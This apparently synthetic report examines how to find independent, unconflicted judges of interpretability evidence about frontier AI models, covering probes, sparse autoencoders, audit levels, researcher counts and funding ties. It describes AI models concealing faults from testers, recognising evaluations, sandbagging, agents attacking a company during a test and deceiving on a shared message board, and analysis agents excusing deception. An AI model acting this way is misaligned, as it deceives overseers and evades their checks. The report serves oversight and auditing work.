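# Finding independent judges of interpretability evidence about frontier AI models

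## What an independent judge of interpretability evidence has to do

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces new text. Engineers don't write that arithmetic by hand. They design a training process that sets the model's billions of internal values, called weights. A developer can therefore know exactly how it made a model and still not know why the model gives a particular answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't need to know this to build a model.

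The gap matters most when a model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Testers can look for misalignment in behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Examining the model's internals might avoid this problem, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to try it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used several interpretability methods when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Once such findings affect whether a company may release a model, people will dispute them. An independent judge is a person or panel outside the developer whose job is to say what a disputed finding shows.

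### Two ways of looking inside

A linear probe is the simplest tool. As a model reads a passage, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model registers a statement as false. She collects a few thousand true and false statements, records the activations *h* for each one, and fits a list of coefficients *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. Running the probe on new text takes very little computation, but it is much less clear what the score measures. If the false statements in her collection were also longer, or more often about politics, she may have built a detector of length or politics. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen data, and that they detect correlations in the activations, not causal variables.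 A probe can pick up information that the model carries but never uses.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept in advance. They turned to this method because single neurons in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one reveals little. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations *h* as a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from that list. In a common version, the training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt copy. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in *f* to discourage using many at once, and λ sets the balance. Each entry in *f* is called a "feature". Someone then names the feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so a label such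 as "deception" is an interpretation. Those passages might come from crime novels, for example, in which case the feature may be responding to the genre rather than to deception.

Sharkey and colleagues divide this sort of work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. Disputes are likely to be mostly about the testing. A researcher can suppress a feature and watch whether the behaviour changes, which is better evidence than a correlation, but the result still needs interpretation. A feature that is active around unsafe actions may belong to the process that stops the model from taking them, in which case suppressing it makes the model less safe. Suppressing any feature strongly enough will also damage the model in ways unrelated to the feature's description. And two teams that train autoencoders on the same model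 with different settings can find different features. Someone who has never run these experiments will struggle to tell a sound result from a fragile one, because both are presented as a chart with a clear label.

### An invented dispute

A hypothetical frontier developer, Northfield, is a few weeks from releasing a model. In its safety tests, the model does office work, and at the end testers ask it to report any mistakes it made or rules it broke. It reports very little. Northfield's interpretability team runs a probe for concealment on the same transcripts, and the probe scores high on 30% of them, compared with 2% in ordinary use. The team also finds an autoencoder feature that it has labelled "withholding information". When the team suppresses this feature, the model reports more faults. The team concludes that the model hides things from its testers.

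A second team at Northfield thinks the signal is an artefact. The interpretability team trained its probe on stories about people keeping secrets, and the safety tests are full of passwords and confidential files, so the probe may be detecting secrecy as a topic. On the extra confessions, the second team says the altered model also confesses to faults it never committed.

Northfield has publicly committed to keep any model that conceals its conduct in safety tests away from customers. It therefore won't release this model if the interpretability team is right. If the second team is right, Northfield will release the model and earn a great deal of revenue from it.

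An outsider could make progress on this. She could write new tests that are full of confidential material but give the model nothing to hide, and see whether the probe still scores high. She could suppress randomly chosen features by the same amount and count the confessions. She could also check every confession against the record of what the model did. These experiments are ordinary, but each one requires the model's weights, the test records, the probe's training data, and the judgment to notice when a control has failed.

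### What the judge needs

The Northfield case shows that a judge must meet four requirements: skill with the methods, access to the model, independence, and freedom to publish.

A retired appeal-court judge might have access to Northfield's systems, no ties to the industry and a contract that lets her publish her findings in full. She could follow the argument between the teams, but she couldn't tell whether the random-feature comparison was fair, so she would probably side with whichever team explained itself better. Few people have the skill to judge that comparison.

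A professor who has spent years studying probes has the opposite problem if Northfield gives him only its published report. He can study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can examine, and show that probes of this type often mistake topic for intent. That is useful background, but to find out what happened inside Northfield's model he would need white-box access, meaning access to its weights and activations.

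Suppose the judge left Northfield last year and still holds its shares. She knows the methods better than anyone, she has the weights, and her contract allows her to publish. She concludes that the result is an artefact. She may well be right, but her verdict raises the value of her shares, and people who can't repeat her experiments can't tell whether it reflects her expertise or her financial interest.

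Freedom to publish is the easiest of the four to overlook, since its absence leaves no visible trace. A skilled and independent assessor could establish concealment beyond reasonable doubt and then find that they need Northfield's consent to say so. According to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, a German news report, Anthropic has a similar rule for the lowest of its three tiers of outside assessors, who need its approval to publish their results. Assessors in the higher tiers, who include staff embedded in the company, don't need approval, although Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions.

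The requirements are also hard to meet together. People mostly become skilled with frontier models by working at the organizations that have them, and the developer controls access, so the candidates with the most skill and access are likely to have the most trouble with independence.

### Independence and capture

Financial auditors use the word independence in two senses. An auditor has independence of mind if she reaches her conclusion without letting outside influences distort it. Independence in appearance depends on how a reasonable and well-informed outsider would see her circumstances. A judge can have one without the other. The former employee with shares may be scrupulously honest and still not appear independent. A critic who has never taken money from the industry appears independent, but he would be a bad judge of Northfield's probe because he decided long ago that every developer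 lies.

The judge's circumstances matter as well as her state of mind, because the people who rely on her cannot check the finding themselves or see into her mind, and so have only her circumstances to go on. A conflict of interest, in the usual sense, is a financial, professional or personal tie that *could* bias a judgment, whether or not it does.

Capture occurs when the whole supply of people who should judge an industry, rather than just one judge, comes to serve its interests or share its assumptions. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers, because the firms have a lot at stake and organise to get what they want, while the cost to everyone else is spread too thinly to provoke much resistance. A judge of interpretability evidence could have a direct financial tie to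 a developer, through fees or shares, or an indirect one, such as a grant from a donor who holds a stake in the developer.

Career interests can also compromise a judge's independence, even without any payment. A young researcher who hopes to work at Northfield in two years has a reason to judge it gently, and so does a senior researcher whose students apply there.

The last route is through shared assumptions. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture. He argued that regulators can come to see things as bankers do because they identify with bankers as a group, look up to them and move in the same circles. A disclosure form would not reveal this. In the Northfield dispute, a panel whose members all learned interpretability from the same few people might never consider that the feature's label could be wrong.

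The conditions for this kind of capture exist in interpretability. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside academics and researchers from non-profits, which suggests that people inside and outside the companies know each other well. But the same review is blunt about the field's weaknesses, and one of its headings states that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. A field wholly captured by shared assumptions would be unlikely to publish that. Close ties are therefore a reason to examine candidates carefully, but they are far from proof that the candidates lack independence.

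### How deep an outside check can go

Besides skill and independence, which are qualities of the judge, the work requires access, which is a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an outside auditor can be in conclusions about a developer's safety and security practices. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's word.

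| Level | Typical length | Access to the model | What can still escape the auditor | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box: mainly inputs and outputs, across several versions | Any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box: partial access to internals | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
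| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors may use a model's internals for particular purposes, such as investigating sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. At AAL-3, the methods include comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models. AAL-3 would suit a dispute like Northfield's, but Brundage and colleagues say it is uncertain when it will be ready, and their guess of early 2027 assumes that significant investment begins soon. They also say that an AAL-3 audit assumes at least one of the auditors is honest and competent, so it still depends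 on the supply of good judges.

Northfield's judge would need only part of AAL-3, though. The levels measure confidence in a whole company, and an AAL-3 auditor has authority to examine any system, process or decision over several years. The judge has one question about one model, so she needs AAL-3's white-box access and interpretability work for perhaps a couple of months. That should cost far less than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for the upper levels, and may be closer to the $300,000 to $600,000 they estimate for an AAL-1 engagement.

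A judge who visits for only two months has to trust that the weights and test records Northfield gives her are the ones in dispute. This puts her in much the same position as an AAL-1 auditor, who takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues have auditors at AAL-2 and above confirm that the model they examine is the one the company deploys, and a judge would want at least that check.

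### Who checked the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is a recent one that relies on interpretability evidence. Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

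The evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 respectively.

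If the 43% figure is right, a good audit result may be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere than it seems. cheema presses the question of how much weaker, arguing that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on behaviour, and that the card's wording leaves even its prevalence unclear. Anthropic had already listed as a limitation in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It nonetheless assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, drawing partly on interpretability research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

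Help Net Security also names three outside bodies that tested the underlying model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to the newsletter review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's section of the card covered the model's ability to do AI research and development. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute tested the alignment of earlier Claude models. It placed them in simulated scenarios as research assistants at a frontier developer and looked at whether they would sabotage safety research. This is a serious test of behaviour, but it does not involve checking someone else's interpretation of a model's activations.

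So no outsider is publicly known to have re-examined the readouts behind the 43%, though one of the three testers may have done so privately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, suggests a similar division of labour. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, METR's outside testing again concerned AI research and development, and the alignment chapter includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The public challenge to the 43% came from someone working from the published card, who could argue that the wording leaves the figure's meaning open but had no activations to settle it.

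## Counting the people qualified to judge

A body that wanted to settle Northfield's dispute would first need to know how many potential judges exist. Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence such as staff pages, author lists and workshop attendance. A reasonable estimate from that evidence is that a few hundred people do interpretability research, and perhaps five of them could judge a case like Northfield's at a few weeks' notice. The first figure is fairly reliable, but the second depends mostly on assumptions and changes a lot when they change.

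### How many people do interpretability research

The most detailed public headcount of AI safety researchers, from September 2025, lists about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety (two half-time researchers count as one) at nearly 70 organisations. Interpretability is among the three largest categories. The ten groups listed under it total 122: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire (a company that builds interpretability tools), 15 at the research lab Transluce, 12 in David Bau's group at Northeastern University, and 26 in six smaller groups.

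The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and made an intuitive guess. For a large company, the guess could easily be wrong by a third.

The categories are a bigger problem here than the guesswork, because each organisation is assigned only one. Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team, but all 30 full-time equivalents counted at the company are listed under miscellaneous safety research. OpenAI's 15 are listed under language-model safety, and everyone counted at Anthropic is listed under interpretability, whatever they work on.

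The headcount also omits university researchers whose groups don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected to this soon after publication, and said his own centre had about 18 technical full-time equivalents, not the 10 listed. He thought many Chinese groups were missing too. Another reader noticed that revisions to the count had consistently raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times the published one. That inference is shaky, since the compiler had also changed how the count treated an organisation's growth, but like the academic's complaint, it suggests the count is too low.

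The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a rough way to correct the headcount. When Sharkey and colleagues published the review in January 2025, nine of its 29 authors were at universities, five were at frontier developers, six were at Apollo Research and nine were elsewhere. Only about ten belonged to groups listed under interpretability in the headcount. If the authors are typical of the field, the 122 people in the headcount are about a third of it and the whole field is about 350. Apollo, which tests models for safety risks, put the review together, so its staff are probably over-represented, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to about 280. The authors, many of them senior, are not a random sample, but 300 seems a fair middle figure.

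Workshop attendance suggests an upper limit on the number of qualified judges. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Some were surely students or curious researchers from other areas. Far fewer people get a paper into a specialist workshop in a given year. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for a workshop on the inner workings of language models.

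The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) looked for reviewers among people who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. That standard is sensible for a workshop, where a bad review can get a paper rejected, but it would be low for a dispute that decides whether a company can release a model.

### Whether most experts work for frontier developers

In the field as a whole, most interpretability experts almost certainly don't work for frontier developers. If they did, independent judges would be harder to find.

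Anthropic's 40 people are a third of the 122 in the headcount. If every safety researcher listed at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also did interpretability, which is unrealistic, the three companies would have 85 of 167 people, just over half. Adding the university researchers missing from the headcount would lower that share. Some readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, so the one-third figure is uncertain too.

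The review's author list gives a lower share, five of 29, or 17%. One of those five did his part of the work before he joined Anthropic. The list is also nearly two years old, and people in this field change jobs often, so the share may be different today.

Conference papers support the same conclusion. One analysis used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety, and interpretability was the largest topic, with 657. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most a tenth of the total. These figures cover all safety topics, not just interpretability. They also understate the companies' share somewhat, because the analysis missed some affiliations and Anthropic publishes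 a lot of its interpretability work on its own website. The undercount would have to be very large for the companies to have contributed to most of the papers.

More of the people who have worked on a frontier model's internals are probably inside developers than outside, because a developer's interpretability staff do this work every day and outsiders need an invitation. Some outsiders will have gained the experience in a previous job at a developer, and others through an assessment. The second group is growing. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had chosen four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and that Goodfire expected "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models for interpretability work. Goodfire's staff will gain this scarce experience, though through working with OpenAI.

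People who say the experts all work for the companies may be thinking of the few dozen with hands-on frontier experience, while those who disagree may be counting the few hundred who write the papers. The number of candidates for a body looking for independent judges depends heavily on which group it thinks it needs.

### From researchers to available judges

The table below starts with everyone in the field and narrows to the people who could take Northfield's case. Each percentage is the share of the previous row that remains.

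| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does interpretability research | 122 | 300 | 600 | Sourced at both ends (headcount, workshop attendance); middle calculated from the author list |
| Knows the methods in dispute | 41 (33%) | 150 (50%) | 400 (67%) | Assumed |
| Has worked on a frontier model's internals | 12 (30%) | 60 (40%) | 200 (50%) | Assumed |
| Works outside the frontier developers | 3 (25%) | 24 (40%) | 100 (50%) | Assumed |
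| Could start within weeks | 0 (10%) | 5 (20%) | 40 (40%) | Assumed, with one loose comparison |

The second row exists because interpretability is a broad field. Some researchers design models to be easier to interpret, and others develop theory. A person can be excellent at either and never have trained a probe or suppressed a feature in a large language model, the techniques at issue in Northfield's dispute.

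The middle figures in the next two rows are based on a guess about the companies. Anthropic has about 40 interpretability researchers. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI have another 30 between them, and half of the 70 know the methods in dispute, that makes about 35 insiders, all with frontier experience. About 25 outsiders with similar experience would bring the total to 60, but the 25 is the least certain number in the table. The next step excludes all the insiders, including those at Northfield's rivals, because Northfield is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor's employee.

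The closest thing to a measurement of availability comes from a different group, machine-learning consultancies. Researchers who wanted to know whether these firms could do AI safety work approached 97 of them about a work trial, and 20, or about one in five, applied. That rate may be optimistic for judges such as professors, who are busy during term and don't sell their time for a living as consultancies do.

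The middle column ends at five people. Changing one assumption at a time to its cautious or generous value gives a result between two and ten. Changing them all together gives a result between zero and 40, but the generous column is hard to believe. It assumes that a hundred people outside the developers have worked on frontier internals. It also starts from a workshop audience that included newcomers, so its percentages at every later step should be lower than in the other columns, but they are higher.

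The two assumptions that matter most are the size of the field and availability. An appointing body has little control over the size of the field, but it could increase availability by paying people a retainer to keep time free. Doubling availability to 40% would increase the number of candidates from five to ten.

A body could gain more by relaxing the requirement in the third row. Working on large open-weight models can teach people much of what Northfield's judge has to do, such as writing control tests or suppressing random features for comparison. If this experience were enough, and 120 of the 150 people who know the methods had either it or frontier experience, the count would rise by 60. All 60 would be outsiders, because the insiders who know the methods are already counted. That would bring the number of outsiders to 84, of whom about 17 could start within weeks.

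Someone who has never examined the internals of a frontier model may take longer to learn Northfield's tools, and may mistake a normal quirk of such models for a finding. But on a panel of three, probably only one member needs to have seen such quirks before. Requiring frontier experience of every member would rule out most of the independent candidates.

The count of five does not account for who funds these people. Even if none of them had a conflict of interest, five people could not fill separate three-person panels for two developers with disputes in the same month.

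### Training more people

The September 2025 headcount implies that the number of technical safety researchers grows by about 21% a year. At that rate, the field doubles in a little under four years, and five available judges become ten by about 2030 if the percentages in the table stay the same. The growth estimate is rough because it assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff every year since its founding. This overstates the field's early size, so the true growth rate may well be higher.

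Training programmes account for some of this growth. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new researchers with mentors. Its summer 2024 cohort spent ten weeks in Berkeley researching subjects including mechanistic interpretability, and one member later co-founded Decode Research, which is listed in the headcount as a two-person interpretability group. By early 2026, MATS had roughly 560 alumni across all subjects. It also led 48 of the papers in the analysis of conference papers, more than any other safety organisation included.

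These numbers are large compared with a field of about 300 people. If only a fifth of the alumni had specialised in interpretability, they would make up more than a third of the field. But where alumni go next matters at least as much as how many there are. Graduates can gain the experience a judge needs by joining a frontier developer, but they can't serve as judges while they work there. Those who join a university can serve, though they may never see a frontier model's activations. More training therefore enlarges the field, but it may not increase the number of experienced people who work outside the developers.

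Developers also train researchers themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short notes from its interpretability team, includes work from the company's Fellows Program on a new variant of the sparse autoencoder. This is probably some of the best training available, but it also spreads shared assumptions. A fellow who later becomes a professor would look like an outsider, even though she would have learned from Anthropic's team what a convincing result looks like.

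In ten weeks, a person can learn to train a probe and perhaps write a paper, but learning to spot a failed control in other people's work usually takes a few years of running experiments and seeing controls fail.

### Borrowing from neighbouring fields

Some of the questions in Northfield's dispute are statistical. One is whether the gap between 30% and 2% is meaningful if the two sets of transcripts also differ in topic. Another is how many random features the team should suppress before it concludes that the "withholding information" feature is special. A good statistician could answer both without interpretability expertise, and there are far more statisticians than interpretability researchers. But a statistician would probably miss faults specific to the tools, such as an autoencoder's sensitivity to its settings.

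Neuroscientists have a different advantage because they have met some of the same problems in brains. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the idea of the single neuron as the basic unit came from neuroscience and ran into trouble in both brains and artificial networks. A neuroscientist who has lived through that history is likely to be wary of a neat label on a feature. The two fields are already in contact. The organisers of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop set out to bring cognitive scientists and interpretability researchers together, and they also hoped for contributions from vision science and philosophy of mind.

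Commercial consultancies are a less obvious source of judges. The researchers who ran the work trial found 403 organisations offering broad machine-learning consulting, which employ 1,121 highly technical researchers by their middle estimate (80% interval 252 to 3,165). They invited eight of the 20 applicants to take part, and five received at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. These results are encouraging, but the trial covered safety work in general, and someone who can build a good evaluation in a month may still need much longer to develop judgment about activations. A consultancy may also have frontier developers as clients, or want them as clients, which could make it less independent.

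All these people would be most useful as members of a panel. A statistician and a neuroscientist sitting with one interpretability specialist could probably handle Northfield's case, and would be less likely than three specialists to take the field's habits for granted. The panel would still need the specialist, and if it has only one, the other two members will find it hard to overrule her on anything technical.

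### Delegating the work to AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also help by reducing how much of a scarce expert's time each case takes. An agent could write the control tests for Northfield's probe overnight, or check thousands of confessions against the record. Outside investigators have already relied on agents under pressure and reported the results candidly.

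In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed sub-agents.

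The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators didn't learn about several parts of the story they now consider central until their third and last visit, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

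The agents' work was hard to check because they wrote well over a thousand pages, and a short excerpt from a transcript made little sense without a lot of context. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer substantially to the agents. The retired appeal-court judge had the same problem with Northfield's two teams, though the investigators here were experts.

The analysis agents were also biased, tending to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because the culprit had approval from "the board", which was a message board where the misbehaving agents talked to each other. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved. METR also couldn't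 rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, since copies of the model had taken part in the incident, although nobody noticed a specific case of lying.

Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI currently falls short. That seems right about relying on agents alone, but it is too pessimistic about using them at all. METR thinks a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without agents. Better prompts helped somewhat. The task was also especially hard to check, because the agents were summarising a long and confusing story.

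An agent's work would be easier to check in an interpretability dispute. If an agent suppresses 500 random features and reports how many confessions each one produced, the judge can rerun 20 of them and compare the results. She can also read the code, which is much shorter than the transcripts. It would be riskier for her to let the agent decide which controls to run, or to ask it for an overall opinion on whether the model was hiding something, because the appointing body hired her to make those judgments.

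The judge would also have to choose which model to use. METR's investigators used OpenAI's model to study OpenAI's agents, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. A judge who did the same at Northfield would be using a possibly dishonest model, or a closely related one, to help decide whether that model was honest. A rival's model would avoid this problem, but Northfield might not give it access to its weights. The best compromise is probably a capable open-weight model running on Northfield's own computers. Even if it makes more mistakes, the judge can test it beforehand on cases where she already knows the answer.

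## Tracing who funds the candidates

Suppose an appointing body has found five people who could take Northfield's case. Before choosing among them, it has to find out who funds them and who funds those funders, because some of the money in this field originally comes from people who own shares in frontier developers.

To trace a candidate's funding, the body lists everything of value that she or her employer has received in the past few years, including free services, and notes who gave it, how much and when. It then does the same for each giver, and can stop when it reaches a developer, someone with a stake in a developer, or a source that plainly has no stake, such as a government department. Most of the difficulty comes from givers who don't publish their accounts.

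### How money gets from a developer to a judge

The most direct financial tie is payment by the developer being assessed. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays for embedded assessors from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so an unfavourable report could put two sources of income at risk. Outside evaluations typically happen when a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Either way, the developer can choose not to invite the same evaluators back.

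Developers also provide free use of their models. The $400,000 of credits that METR's investigators used at OpenAI is one example, and the training programme MATS values the ChatGPT and coding subscriptions it received from OpenAI in 2026 at $120,000. An evaluator who relies on free credits would need other funding if they stopped. Losing access to unreleased models would be worse, because money can't replace it. One interviewee told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that companies grant this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

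A judge or her employer may own shares in a developer, or a developer may own part of the judge's employer. Either tie lasts until the owner sells, whereas a tie based on a fee ends when the job does.

The longest funding chains pass through donors, as they do for a candidate who trained at MATS in 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $11.8 million received that year from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust holds money for donors and pays it out on their advice, so a bank statement might show only the trust's name. Coefficient's largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz says the couple's Anthropic shares are in their foundation.

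So a chain of grants connects the candidate to Anthropic, though only weakly, because she has already spent the money and nothing in the chain gives Anthropic a say over who gets a place at MATS. But MATS received about $20 million from Coefficient and Good Ventures together in 2025, so a body choosing judges may find the same two funders behind several of its candidates. It wouldn't see that overlap by checking any one candidate alone.

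### What the system cards reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some developers fund the organisations that help evaluate them.

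The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies the funding, and that the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. A test of this kind compares the real pattern of grants with many random ones. Suppose ten funders made 20 grants, split 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, which is 1 if one funder makes every grant and 0.1 if all ten make two each. In this example it is 0.225. If the 20 grants were assigned to funders at random, the measure would average about 0.145 and would reach 0.225 less than one time in a hundred.

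A non-random pattern of funding is unsurprising, though, because funders differ in size and specialise. Grants for malaria research or medieval history would probably look non-random too. The finding makes it likely that candidates share funders, but whether that matters depends on who the funders are and what they own.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that its map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. The best-known example of what such a map can miss is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, published it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on the same problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems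 hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

In January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its arrangement with OpenAI on FrontierMath until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. Anyone who traced Epoch's funding in the first weeks after publication would have found no link between OpenAI and FrontierMath. An appointing body should therefore ask each candidate whether any agreement prevents them from naming a funder. A candidate bound by such an agreement may be unable to identify the funder, but can still decline the appointment.

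Epoch AI is now much more open about its finances. Its *Funders* page lists its work for OpenAI, including two further projects in 2026, and for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The page also discloses that Epoch invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations listed with an amount, or about 96%. These figures leave out small gifts and contract income.

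### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient is the most important donor in this area. Critics have made strong claims about its ties to Anthropic, some better supported than others.

Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors in its first funding round, in May 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake, which *Forbes* valued at $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. *Forbes* later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which relays these figures, calculates that 0.8% would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The two estimates are too far apart to rely on either. The latest tax filing from Good Ventures doesn't show the stake's value, because it groups private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic.

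Moskovitz replies that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. That removes the most obvious motive, but a foundation with more money can do more of what its founders care about, so they still have a reason to want the shares to rise. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has pointed out that the shares didn't go to Coefficient itself. That is true, but it matters less while most of the money Coefficient directs still comes from Good Ventures. In his annual letter, Berger reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors.

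Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. He no longer runs Coefficient, although critics often describe the family tie between the two organizations as if it were current. Berger has been Coefficient's chief executive since 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and that past overlap may deserve as much attention as the marriage.

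Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* would catch some of these conflicts. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and the legal team can require them to step aside. Staff can't trade in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining the boards of its grantees. The public summary covers the people who recommend grants but not what the donors own, which is the tie that matters here.

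Accounts of these ties also need to be checked against each other. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's giving across all causes since 2011 at about $336 million, but elsewhere gives the same figure for AI safety alone. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts the overall total at $7 billion. The essay also reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell to $22,060 in 2024, and treats this as a sign of how fragile such funding is. But Smith reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. The 2024 figure was accurate for that tax year, but it was a poor guide to Redwood's finances by the time its researcher investigated OpenAI, and anyone who checked only that year's filing would have missed Redwood's most important funder.

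### Other donors with stakes in developers

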